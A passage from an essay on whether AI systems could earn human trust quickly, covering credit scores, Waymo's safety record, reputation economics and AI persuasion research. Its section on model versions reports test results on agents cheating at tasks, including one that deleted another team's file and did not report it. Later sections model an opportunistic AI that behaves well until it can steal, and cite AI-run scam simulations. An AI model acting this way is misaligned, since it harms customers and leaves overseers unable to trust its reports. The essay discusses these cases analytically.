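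### Lenders who count months

American consumer lenders do take elapsed time into account. FICO, whose credit scores most large US lenders consult, scores a person only if at least one of their accounts has been open for six months and at least one has an entry from the past six months, according to its consumer site, myFICO. Someone who opened her first ten credit cards in January and paid every bill on time would still have no score in May.

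FICO's six-month minimum makes sense if payments aren't independent. Ten cards produce about 60 payments in six months, but a cardholder who loses her job may miss all ten payments in the same month. FICO says it needs the minimum to judge a consumer's current financial position.

VantageScore, a competitor, sets the threshold lower. Its *4.0 Fact Sheet* (2021) advertises a model that can score about 40 million more people than conventional ones, "without relaxing standards". According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, the model uses machine learning to get more information out of short credit histories. FICO replies that the standards are lower, and points to a group of these consumers in VantageScore's own data, none of whom scores 700 or higher. FICO argues that these consumers aren't ready for credit and that another scoring model won't change that. Both companies sell scores, so neither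 is neutral. But even if VantageScore is right, a lender that can score someone with a short history may still be unwilling to lend them much.

Business lending is closer to the invented case than consumer lending is, since no bank lends $200 million based on a consumer credit score. Allen Berger and Gregory Udell (1995), in *Relationship Lending and Lines of Credit in Small Firm Finance*, found that small American firms with longer banking relationships paid lower interest rates and were less likely to pledge collateral. Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan (1994), in *The Benefits of Lending Relationships*, found that close ties to a lender mainly made credit easier to get and had a smaller effect on its price.

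Neither study shows that the years themselves matter, rather than the number of observations. A bank that has known a firm for ten years has also seen about 120 monthly statements, so the two effects are hard to separate, as with the Kenyan roses. Banks also stop lending to firms that don't repay, so the firms left in long relationships would be safer than average even if their banks had learned nothing else about them.

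### Engineers who count miles

Experience with self-driving cars is usually measured in miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they killed fewer people than human drivers did. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars were just as dangerous, the chance of their driving m million miles without a death would be e^(−0.0109m), which falls to 5% when m is about 275. Driving 275 million miles without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the cars were safer than human drivers. Driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, 100 cars would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and 5,000 cars would take three months.

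Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. Its cars have covered 271 million miles without a driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company claims they had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). It claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

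This record is long enough to show that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, but not how many fewer they kill. The injury figures imply about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, and chance can't explain a gap that large. But at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

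Waymo calculated those reductions itself. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller one, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result may not hold in every city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. If the cars do worse there, tens of millions of miles in other places were a poor guide to their performance in Austin, just as 90 deals in a calm month are a poor guide to what happens when prices jump.

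### Many copies, one record

Waymo can build a record quickly because its cars run the same software, so the behaviour of one is evidence about the rest. Its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A taxi driver who gave 20 rides a day, 250 days a year, would need about ten years to match one of those days. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in the state without a passenger, but those miles still count towards its crash record because an empty car can hit someone.

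Copies of an AI model can pool their records in the same way. If 1,000 copies each complete five deals in a day, their 5,000 deals exceed the roughly 4,600 a buyer would need if unreliable newcomers failed only once in a thousand deals. A human firm can't do this with 1,000 new employees. Their first day provides some evidence about the firm's hiring and training, but one clerk's honesty is weak evidence of another's.

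Pooling also spreads the damage when something goes wrong. A firm can dismiss a clerk who steals and keep its other clerks, but if one copy of a model steals, customers have reason to suspect every other copy. Adding copies produces more cases, but the cases aren't independent because the copies share the model's flaws.

Identical copies also do not always behave alike. The agents in Vaid's experiments acted very differently depending on what they had seen their teammates do. An agent's instructions and the tools it can use may matter just as much. A customer should therefore be careful about which copies' records it adds together. A few thousand correctly processed invoices are good evidence that the model can process invoices, but a company would want other evidence before giving a copy access to its payroll system.

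### A new version every few months

Developers replace their models often, and a new version may behave quite differently from the old one. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing test results that allow a comparison between versions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

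Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, by Doshi and Popa, announced Flash's release on 2 September 2026, and Gray Swan's report on Neon is dated 18 November, eleven weeks later. The two models may be meant for different uses, so the change of version may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 make a fairer comparison, and they cheated in 14.1% and 4.1% of runs. Rates also varied within a generation, from 8.0% to 19.5% among the Gemini 4 models. These are rough estimates, and the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. In both comparisons the newer model cheated less, but a customer who assumed it would behave like the older one would still have been badly wrong.

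Suppose a developer replaces its model every 120 days, and customers think a new version's behaviour has nothing to do with the old one's. The table shows how many results customers would have by the day of replacement and, as percentages, how confident they would be in the model if every result was good, under the assumptions of the original example.

| Verification lag | Results from one deal at a time | Results from 1,000 new deals a day |
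|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 120 (99.8%) | 119,000 (over 99.9%) |
| 30 days | 4 (55%) | 90,000 (over 99.9%) |
| 90 days | 1 (51%) | 30,000 (over 99.9%) |
| 1 year | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |

Pooling helps a lot when the lag is short. With a 30-day lag and 1,000 deals a day, customers reach 99% confidence after about a month and can use it for the remaining three. With a 90-day lag, they have only one month left. Once the lag is longer than the model's working life, no number of copies helps, because the developer withdraws the model before the first result comes in. In the invented case, the credit officer wanted to see a repaid five-year loan. By the time a model's loan was repaid, the developer would have released 15 successors to that model.

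A new version should inherit some of the trust customers had in the old one, since the same developer usually trains it by similar methods. Suppose customers are 99% confident in the old version and think there is an 80% chance that the new one is like it. If it isn't, they would start again from 50%. Their confidence in the new version is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 89%. Getting back to 99% takes 49 more clean deals, which is over half of the original 90.

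Customers might come to trust the developer instead of the version. Waymo presents its 271 million miles as a single record, although its software changed along the way. Anyone who uses that record to judge today's cars is partly trusting Waymo not to release a dangerous update. But a developer builds this kind of record one version at a time. Suppose half of developers never release a bad model, and one in every 20 versions from the rest is bad. Customers then need to see 90 good versions in a row to be 99% confident that a developer is one of those that never release a bad model. At three versions a year, that takes 30 years, and running more copies of each version doesn't shorten it.

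A cautious customer could also keep using the old version, if the developer still offers it. The customer loses little by doing this when new versions are only slightly better, but during a takeoff they would be much better, and the customer's competitors might already be using them.

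## Why trusted stakes rise in steps

The 90 clean deals in the Kenyan rose example are convincing only if unreliable newcomers fail at random. An *opportunist*, a party that behaves well only until cheating pays more than continuing, would complete all 90 and wait for a bigger one to cheat on. Customers can still deal safely with an opportunist if its good name is worth more to it than anything it could steal. A track record therefore gives its holder something to lose, as well as giving customers information. How fast an AI could build this second kind of assurance depends on how much it could steal and how soon anyone would notice.

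### Paying sellers to stay honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. In their model, customers can't judge a product's quality before they buy it, but if a seller cheats one customer, all the others hear about it and stop buying. This punishment fails when competition has pushed prices down to cost, because an honest seller then makes no profit on future sales and does better to sell shoddy goods once at the full price and leave the trade. Customers can prevent this only by paying more than the goods cost to make, a premium that Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money".

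The same premium repays honest sellers for what they invested in their reputation, as Shapiro (1983) showed in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. An earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), derives the size of the premium. Suppose a good batch of parts costs $100,000 to make and a bad one $60,000, each seller makes one batch a year, and buyers discover the quality a year later. At 10% interest, the premium is 10% of the $40,000 that a cheat would save, so a trusted seller charges $104,000. A newcomer gets only $60,000 for its first batch, because if buyers paid more, swindlers would enter the trade, sell one bad batch and leave. An honest newcomer therefore loses $40,000 on its first batch, and the $4,000 a year it earns afterwards is just enough to repay that loss.

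In Shapiro's model, a longer verification lag has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If buyers need ten years to discover quality, the premium rises to about $64,000 a batch, and an honest newcomer has to sell at a $40,000 loss for ten years before anyone will pay it more. The premium also rises when faults are hard to detect. If buyers notice only one bad batch in ten, the premium is ten times as high as if they noticed every one.

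Klein and Leffler pointed out that sellers can also reassure customers by spending money they could not recover if customers left, for example on an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. An AI with a rich owner could do this in its first week. But losing customers works as a punishment only if a cheat can't come back under a new name, and Klein and Leffler assumed that it can't.

### How much a party can be trusted with

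A formula shows how the verification lag affects the temptation to cheat. Suppose an honest seller makes a profit of π a year indefinitely. A cheat makes an extra g a year until customers find out, after Δ years, and then makes nothing. At an interest rate of r, honesty is worth π/r today, while cheating is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−rΔ))/r, because the cheat's income lasts only Δ years. Honesty pays if

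g ≤ π/(e^(rΔ) − 1).

At 10% interest, if cheating takes a year to detect, a seller has reason to stay honest unless cheating would bring in more than about 9.5 times its honest profit. If detection takes a week, the threshold is about 520 times. A dress contractor that steals a few garments from each order could never make that much, so weekly checks would be enough to keep it honest.

The result is very different for a thief who takes a fixed sum S all at once. The thief has the money before anyone notices and keeps earning π until then, so honesty pays only if S ≤ πe^(−rΔ)/r. The limit is about nine years' profit with a one-year lag and almost ten with a one-week lag.

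| Verification lag | Largest extra gain a year, in years' honest profit | Largest single theft, in years' honest profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,650 | 10.0 |
| 1 week | 520 | 10.0 |
| 90 days | 40 | 9.8 |
| 1 year | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 10 years | 0.6 | 3.7 |

Faster checking therefore protects well against a party that cheats a little on every deal, but hardly at all against one that takes everything in an afternoon. In the invented case, the bank could trust a borrower able to run off with the whole $200 million only if that borrower expected about $20 million a year in profits that depended on its reputation. If the borrower expected $1 million a year, the bank could trust it with about $10 million, plus whatever the bank could recover by selling the collateral.

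These limits assume that the business goes on indefinitely and never grows. Klein and Leffler noted that a seller expecting growth needs a smaller premium, since it has more to lose. If profits grow by 5% a year, the limit on a single theft roughly doubles, to 20 years' current profit. A known end date has the opposite effect. Customers won't trust a seller in its last period, because it has no reason to be honest then. That leaves it with nothing to protect in the period before, so customers won't trust it then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler added that trust can survive if customers know a firm will close some day but not when. A takeoff could raise or lower the limit, since an honest AI business might grow very fast, while an opportunistic AI might expect soon to be powerful enough not to need anybody's trust.

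### Why new borrowers take bad risks

A newcomer's reputation may at first be worth too little to keep the newcomer honest. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) models lending to borrowers who have only safe projects, borrowers who have only risky ones, and borrowers who can choose between the two. Lenders see only whether a borrower has ever defaulted, and they stop lending to anyone who has.

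Suppose lenders need to earn 5%, half of new borrowers have only risky projects, and nearly all the others have only safe ones. Risky projects fail one time in ten and then repay nothing, so lenders must charge newcomers 10.5% to cover the expected losses. Defaults remove the risky borrowers over time, so the rate for those who have always repaid falls to 7.8% after ten loans and 5.4% after thirty.

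Another borrower can choose between a safe project, which returns $1.12 for each dollar borrowed, and a risky one, which returns $1.15 but fails one time in ten. On the first loan, the safe project leaves it 1.5 cents per dollar after interest. The risky one leaves it 4 cents on average, because the lender bears most of the loss when the project fails. The borrower's only reason to choose the safe project is to keep borrowing at the lower rates that come later. If it values a payoff one loan away at 80% of the same payoff today, it will choose the risky project until it has repaid 14 loans, and the safe one from then on. But it has only a 23% chance of repaying all 14.

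In this example, the borrower's first 14 repayments are partly luck, and its behaviour improves only once low interest rates have made its record valuable. Diamond found that when few borrowers are bad, reputation can keep borrowers honest from the first loan. An AI that lenders are suspicious of would therefore start with worse incentives than an identical one they already partly trust.

According to *Monitoring and Reputation*, borrowers typically build their first record with a bank that monitors how they use the money, and later borrow without monitoring. For the lowest-rated newcomers, though, monitoring doesn't improve behaviour, and the bank uses it only to decide whom to turn away. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) concludes that owning an asset to pledge can make a borrower keener to build a reputation, provided the asset's price is neither very high nor very low compared with the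 borrower's other income. But collateral may not always help. Asano (2016) extended Diamond's model in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets* and found that reputation can stop restraining risk-taking as borrowers become able to pledge more and interest rates fall.

### Why small deals show so little

Sobel (1985) argued in *A Theory of Credibility* that people can communicate reliability only through what they do. A small deal gives them little chance to do so. Suppose an opportunist expects its reputation to earn it $1 million. It will honour a deal on which it could steal $10,000, and so will an honest party. Since both are certain to behave well, Bayes' rule gives the customer no reason to change its opinion, even after a thousand such deals. The customer learns something only from a deal on which at least some opportunists would have cheated. A newcomer that passes up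 a chance to steal $2 million has shown that it is not an opportunist who values its reputation at $1 million, but it could still be one waiting for a chance to steal $20 million.

Doing the small deals in parallel doesn't get round this. A customer who hands a newcomer a thousand $10,000 deals at once gives it the chance to steal $10 million.

*Bust-out fraud* works because a record of small deals is weak evidence of how someone will handle large ones. A fraudster opens several credit accounts, often under a false identity, pays every bill on time and accepts each increase in the credit limits. After a year or two, the fraudster spends up to every limit within a few days and disappears. Until then, the record looks just like a good customer's. Another year of small payments would not expose the fraud and would probably earn the fraudster higher limits.

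Small deals are much better at testing ability. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, cite a survey of American buyers in developing countries, who often started a new supplier with a small order for a simple product. They mainly wanted to know whether the supplier's manager and workers could meet the buyers' requirements for price, quality and delivery.

A simplified version of Rauch and Watson's model shows when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose a project costs $4 million and returns $10 million if the supplier is competent, and nothing if it isn't. A trial order costs $100,000 and reveals whether the supplier is competent, but the delay reduces the project's net value by 5%. If the buyer puts the chance of competence at 50%, skipping the trial is worth $1 million on average, and running it first is worth $2.75 million. At 95%, skipping the trial is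 worth $5.5 million and running it only $5.3 million, so the buyer skips it. A capable AI could pass such a trial in its first week, and a buyer who doubted only its ability could then place the full order immediately.

### Ten doublings

A customer who doubts a newcomer's honesty has to raise the stakes gradually, waiting to see how each deal turns out before offering a bigger one. Suppose the first deal is worth $10,000 and the customer doubles the amount each time the newcomer proves honest. Reaching $10 million takes ten doublings, which is about two and a half years if the verification lag is 90 days and ten days if it is one day. Extra workers or faster thinking speed this up only if they shorten the lag.

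The doubling rule is an illustration. A customer who quadrupled the stakes each time would reach $10 million in five steps, or 15 months with the 90-day lag. A customer who wanted four good deals in a row at each level before doubling would take ten years. The number of steps grows slowly with the size of the goal. Going from $10,000 to more than the $200 million in the invented case takes 15 doublings, only five more than reaching $10 million.

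The rule also has a serious weakness: a patient opportunist would behave well until the last step and then steal. The customer is protected if the newcomer's future profits grow with the stakes, so that stealing isn't worth it even at the last step. Otherwise the early steps catch only impatient opportunists.

### When opportunists can wait

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, worked out how slowly stakes must rise to catch partners who would otherwise wait to betray. In their model, one party repeatedly decides how much to entrust to another, who either cooperates, so that both profit, or takes what it can and ends the relationship. Some partners gain so much from betrayal that they are sure to betray eventually. The first party wants them to do it early, while little is at stake, but they will wait if they expect the stakes to rise quickly.

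Suppose a betrayal would bring in 30 years' profit at the current stakes, and the interest rate is 10%. By waiting a year, the opportunist loses 10% in interest on what it would have stolen, but it earns a year's honest profit, which is 3.3% of that amount. It will therefore wait if it expects the stakes to rise by more than about 6.7% a year. For a theft worth x years' profit, the fastest rise that doesn't tempt it to wait is

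r − 1/x.

Stakes that rise in this way must always grow more slowly than the interest rate. The formula doesn't include the verification lag, and Hua and Watson proved that stakes still take time to rise even as the period between decisions shrinks towards zero. In one of their examples, a third of partners are trustworthy. With an interest rate of 10% a year, the first party starts at 30% of the full stakes, reaches 90% after about 33 years, and reaches 100% after about 83.

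This result is more pessimistic than sceptics of fast takeoff need, and real relationships often develop much faster. Hua and Watson mention venture capitalists as people who start small, but venture capitalists often invest several times as much in each new round. They can do this partly because they watch the company closely, sit on its board and can sue its founders. The model leaves out these safeguards and relies only on the opportunist's impatience.

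*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) and a 2002 follow-up found a more encouraging result for newcomers in the same model. Trustworthy partners can always build a lasting relationship by starting small enough, however few of them there are. In a version of Hua and Watson's example where only 1% of partners are trustworthy, the first party starts at about 0.6% of the full stakes. Watson also found that stakes can rise faster when each side doubts the other than when only one does.

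An AI might be less patient than the opportunists in these models. If it cares only about what it can gain while in use, and faces a constant risk of replacement that averages once every 120 days, it would discount the future at more than 300% a year. Stakes could then double about every 80 days without tempting it to wait for larger stakes. But because of this impatience, its customers could safely let it control only about four months' profit, instead of ten years'. A company that outlasts each version has a longer horizon, so customers have more reason to trust the company than the AI it currently uses.

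Experiments give some support to starting small. Hua and Watson describe one in which people who could choose the stakes of a two-round game used a small first round to achieve cooperation. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) reports more mixed results. When players knew little about each other's motives, the option to raise stakes gradually helped them build trust, but the two sides sometimes earned less in total than when they could only trust fully or not at all. An honest AI and its customers could similarly lose more from years of undersized deals than they gain by starting small.

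### Which delays AI could shorten

An AI that could check work faster would speed up any climb that depends on the verification lag. Software is the clearest case. A human reviewer might need two weeks to examine a contractor's code, while an AI might need an hour and could prove mathematically that parts of the code do what they should. A hidden flaw designed to stay inactive until a certain date would be harder to rule out. The customer would also need a checker that didn't share the contractor's faults, so if the contractor were an AI, a copy of it would be a poor choice.

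Cameras and sensors could also count and inspect 500 garments as they left the contractor and again when they reached the manufacturer, which would show whether the contractor or the trucker had taken the missing 20. An AI could compare invoices, bank payments and stock records every night instead of once a quarter. Rauch and Watson noted that buyers' routine monitoring gives a supplier much less opportunity to cheat, so better checking might let a customer skip some steps and move through the rest faster.

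A loan is harder to speed up, because nobody can see whether a borrower will repay after five years until five years have passed. The bank can ask for monthly instalments, which reveal some problems early, but an opportunist would pay the first few to keep the rest of the money. It can also release the $200 million in parts, paying for the factory's foundations first and for the machines only once the building is up. This limits how much the borrower can steal at once, but the bank then has to wait for the builders.

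Some faults take years to appear, no matter who looks for them. Shapiro gives the example of a buyer who expects a washing machine to last ten years, though its guarantee covers only one. A manufacturer can imitate years of use by running the motor day and night, and an AI might design a better test, but it is harder to imitate the effect of 30 winters of damp and frost on a building. A larger drug trial finds rare side effects sooner because more people take the drug at once. But if a side effect takes ten years to develop, adding patients doesn't make it appear sooner.

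## Familiarity and closeness, and how far AI shortens them

People who deal with each other for a long time, like the special partners in the New York dress trade, learn how the other works, develop shared habits and sometimes become fond of each other. This familiarity and closeness is distinct from a track record or money at stake, so it could take years to develop even if a track record didn't.

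### What haste costs

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, described *time compression diseconomies*, the extra cost, or poorer result, of building an asset in less time. They introduced the idea with a story about a British lord who tells an American visitor that his beautiful lawn took good soil, the best seed, plenty of watering and 500 years of upkeep. They also argued that a business student learns less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

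Dierickx and Cool counted customers' trust among the assets that a firm has to build because it cannot buy them. Trust "must be earned through a history of honest dealings", they wrote. But they did not show that customers trust a firm less if it earns their trust quickly, and they noted that many assets can be built quickly without penalty. They also pointed out that a rival can sometimes do without the asset. Canon, for example, had no service network to match Xerox's, so it designed copiers that needed less service.

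Even if building familiarity faster takes more total effort, a firm may be able to make that effort. Suppose two firms that spend T months getting to know each other, putting in s units of effort a month, reach a familiarity of T × s^a, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.9, reaching the same familiarity in a tenth of the time takes about 1.3 times as much total effort. If a is 0.5, it takes 10 times as much, and if a is 0.2, it takes 10,000 times as much. A tireless AI might manage the extra effort in the first two cases. For Premise 3 to hold, a must be somewhere near 0.2, or the partner must be unable to put in the extra effort.

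The evidence on real firms is mixed. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom improved their success rates less when they gained experience faster. This effect was larger for clinics that mainly treated complex cases, and smaller for those that employed someone to coordinate the different specialists. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) found nearly the opposite in 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. About 88% of them would have cost less if the company had built them faster, and finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average.

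Neither study measured trust. The clinics were learning a skill, which is closest to two firms learning to work together, and the oil companies were building things. The oil estimates also describe small changes to the companies' actual pace, so a company that saves money by finishing a month early could still lose a lot of money by trying to finish in a tenth of the time.

The oil projects suggest, though, that things don't always have to take as long as they usually do. If most companies build more slowly than would be cheapest, many business relationships may also develop more slowly than they need to. Two managers who meet four times a year will take years to get to know each other, partly because they meet so rarely.

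### Managers who have to get used to each other

The economist Edith Penrose applied a similar idea to managers within a firm in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers who have worked together know things about each other and about the firm that no outsider can bring. New managers learn these things by working alongside the existing ones, who have less time to plan further expansion while they teach. Penrose concluded that this limits how fast a firm can grow, though not how large it can become.

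If each manager can train one newcomer to the required standard in a year, the number of managers doubles every year. A firm with ten managers then needs almost seven years to reach 1,000, or almost seven months if the training takes a month.

Ben Kuhn described the problem from a manager's point of view in *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly* (2024), adapted from a document he wrote for the AI company Anthropic. He did not fully trust two of his managers to plan their teams' work, because they had joined about a week earlier. Two months later they were doing very well. He says people can work independently once each can predict well what the other would decide, and both know this. Until then they have to check each other's work. He once saw engineers build something they thought unnecessary because getting permission to leave it out would have taken longer.

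Checking takes more work as a team grows. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, and 1,000 people form almost half a million. Kuhn doubted that a large, fast-growing company could ever have full trust between every pair. A reader of the essay commented that partial trust is much less useful than full trust, because checking even a few details of someone's work can take a lot of background knowledge.

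This is one manager's experience, and two months is short compared with a takeoff that lasts years. Kuhn also thought effort speeds up the process. He recommended regular one-to-one meetings, trial tasks and frequent progress reports, and he praised the hour-long talks that Anthropic's chief executive gave about every two weeks to explain his thinking to the whole company. An AI could report its progress every hour and explain each decision on request, but its colleagues would still have to read the reports.

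A firm staffed by copies of one AI model would mostly avoid Penrose's limit, because each new copy would start with whatever the developer had taught the others. The firm could go from 10 managers to 1,000 in a day. The limit would still apply wherever the copies had to work with people, and those people might have to get used to the AI again whenever the developer replaced the model.

### Two hundred hours

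Personal attachment seems the least likely part of a relationship to speed up. Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication at the University of Kansas, estimated how long friendships take to form. According to the university's *How to make friends?* (2018), he asked 355 adults who had recently moved about one person they had met since. He also asked 112 new students about two people each had met in their first two weeks, and asked again four and seven weeks later. He estimated that two people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends, and more than 200 to become close friends. Hours spent working together counted for less, so an AI that meets people only on business would probably need more time to become close to them.

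Two people who see each other for two hours a week need almost two years to reach 200 hours. But Hall found that some students spent a third of their waking hours in a month with one good friend, and at that rate they would reach 200 hours in less than six weeks. Concentrating the hours may also help. Wellman, in *331 Time & Close Friendship*, reports Hall's finding that spending about 43 hours together in the first three weeks doubles the chance that acquaintances become casual friends. Michigan Public (2026) likewise advises people to fit the hours into the first several weeks, before the initial interest fades. Some of this pattern must arise because people choose to spend more time with those they already like.

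A feeling of closeness can arise much faster. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Arthur Aron and his colleagues had pairs of strangers take turns answering 36 increasingly personal questions. After about 45 minutes, these pairs felt closer than pairs who had made small talk. The researchers thought the exercise was unlikely to have produced loyalty or commitment, which might take longer to develop. A supplier deciding whether to ship on credit cares much more about loyalty than about closeness.

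Film crews are a better counterexample, because their members often meet on the first morning, rely on each other's work at once, and part for good a few weeks later. In 1996, the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer called this "swift trust". On their account, crew members start by trusting each other's roles. The director has never met the camera operator, but assumes that whoever hired her checked that she could do the job, and that she wants to be hired again. The crew saves time by relying on training, hiring and gossip that the film industry took decades to develop. People could trust an AI this quickly only if they already had a similar reason to trust whoever filled its role.

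### Feeling close to an AI

Several experiments have tested whether people grow close to AI as readily as to each other. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) gave 492 students a 15-minute written version of Aron's exercise. Each student answered eight questions, either personal or small talk, and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The partner was either a real student or a fictional one created by PaLM 2, a Google model already out of date when the study appeared. The students then rated how close they felt to their partner on a nine-point scale.

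When the questions were personal and the students believed every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48 on average) than to the real students (3.85). The AI's characters revealed more about themselves, which the researchers think explains the difference. With small talk, the real students scored higher, but the gap could be due to chance.

Students also felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI, whoever had written the answers. They gave an average rating of 3.72, compared with 4.17 among those who thought their partner was human, and they wrote shorter answers. Their closeness ratings still rose by about one point over the 15 minutes, so believing that a partner is an AI weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

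The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner responded to what a student wrote. The students still came to feel closer to their partners, which suggests that the feeling is a poor guide to how a partner would treat them. Kleinert and colleagues also had the students play a game in which they could entrust real money to their partner. Because 47.4% of them handed over the maximum, there was too little variation for a useful comparison, and the researchers dropped the game from the analysis. Many students were evidently willing to risk a few euros on a near-stranger, but this doesn't show whether feeling close made them more willing.

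*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer acquaintance by simulating scams in which criminals befriend or court their victims before asking for money. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. They trusted the AI more. The difference was clear for emotional trust, but for reliability it could have been chance. When each partner suggested installing a harmless app, about ten people (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. The participants had agreed to chat every day, and they had no money at risk.

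Real scams are stronger evidence against premise 3. Gressel and colleagues report that the criminals, most of whom are still human, build trust over weeks or months, and that victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. So some people will risk their savings on a relationship much shorter than a five-year credit history. These victims are not typical, because the criminals look for people who are lonely or otherwise easy to manipulate and abandon the others. A bank's loan committee would be a harder target, though an AI might need to find only one careless lender among thousands.

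### Changing minds in fourteen minutes

AI can also change people's minds without getting to know them first. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 written conversations. In conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, AI models shifted opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

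The advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A negotiator who insisted on short messages and slow replies might lose much less to an AI.

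In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about larger ones.

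Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026 and offered them another £1, but could no longer detect any effect on donations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the humans' effect had disappeared. An AI that relied on persuasion to keep a business partner would therefore have to keep persuading her, unless she had signed a contract, which would still bind her if she changed her mind.

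Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that work, note that the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that lead to action, and that packing in information works less well for prompting action than for changing opinions.

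Longer acquaintance with an AI may not make it more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

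The experiment shows that weeks of contact add little if the AI seldom gets to make its case. It doesn't show that familiarity is useless, because the hidden arguments came up only when users raised the subject, which may have been rare, and the people who had the open conversation had also been using a chatbot beforehand. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy.

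In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that the strong results from persuasion experiments haven't carried over to the real world, because AI systems "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". People may also listen more warily once they know what an AI is after, and a borrower's intentions are obvious from the start. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy positions, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people learn beforehand that it intends to persuade them.

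### From liking to lending

Lending an AI $200 million is a very different decision from installing an app it suggests. A bank that earns 5% on a loan and loses everything in a default needs to be at least 95.2% sure of repayment to break even, since 1/1.05 is 0.952. Suppose the credit officer thinks the AI has a 70% chance of repaying, and the AI can raise her estimate by 12.9 points, as much as AI moved opinions in the experiments. She would then put the chance at about 83% and still refuse.

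She would also have good reason to distrust her own change of mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly listeners felt they had been lied to. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A bank that knew this would give less weight to how convincing an applicant seemed, and more to documents and the judgment of people who had never spoken to them.

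Liking and persuasion matter more when little is at stake. The dress contractor who worked at half price did so as a favour to a friend. An AI that people enjoy dealing with might get a meeting, a quick reply or a small trial order sooner than a dull one. That could be enough to start a track record, since a persuasive AI needs only one person to take a small first risk.

### The other side's hours

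Building a relationship takes time from both sides, and a human partner has far less time to give than an AI. If a purchasing manager needs 100 hours to get to know a new AI supplier well and can spare ten hours a week, the process takes ten weeks, however fast the AI thinks.

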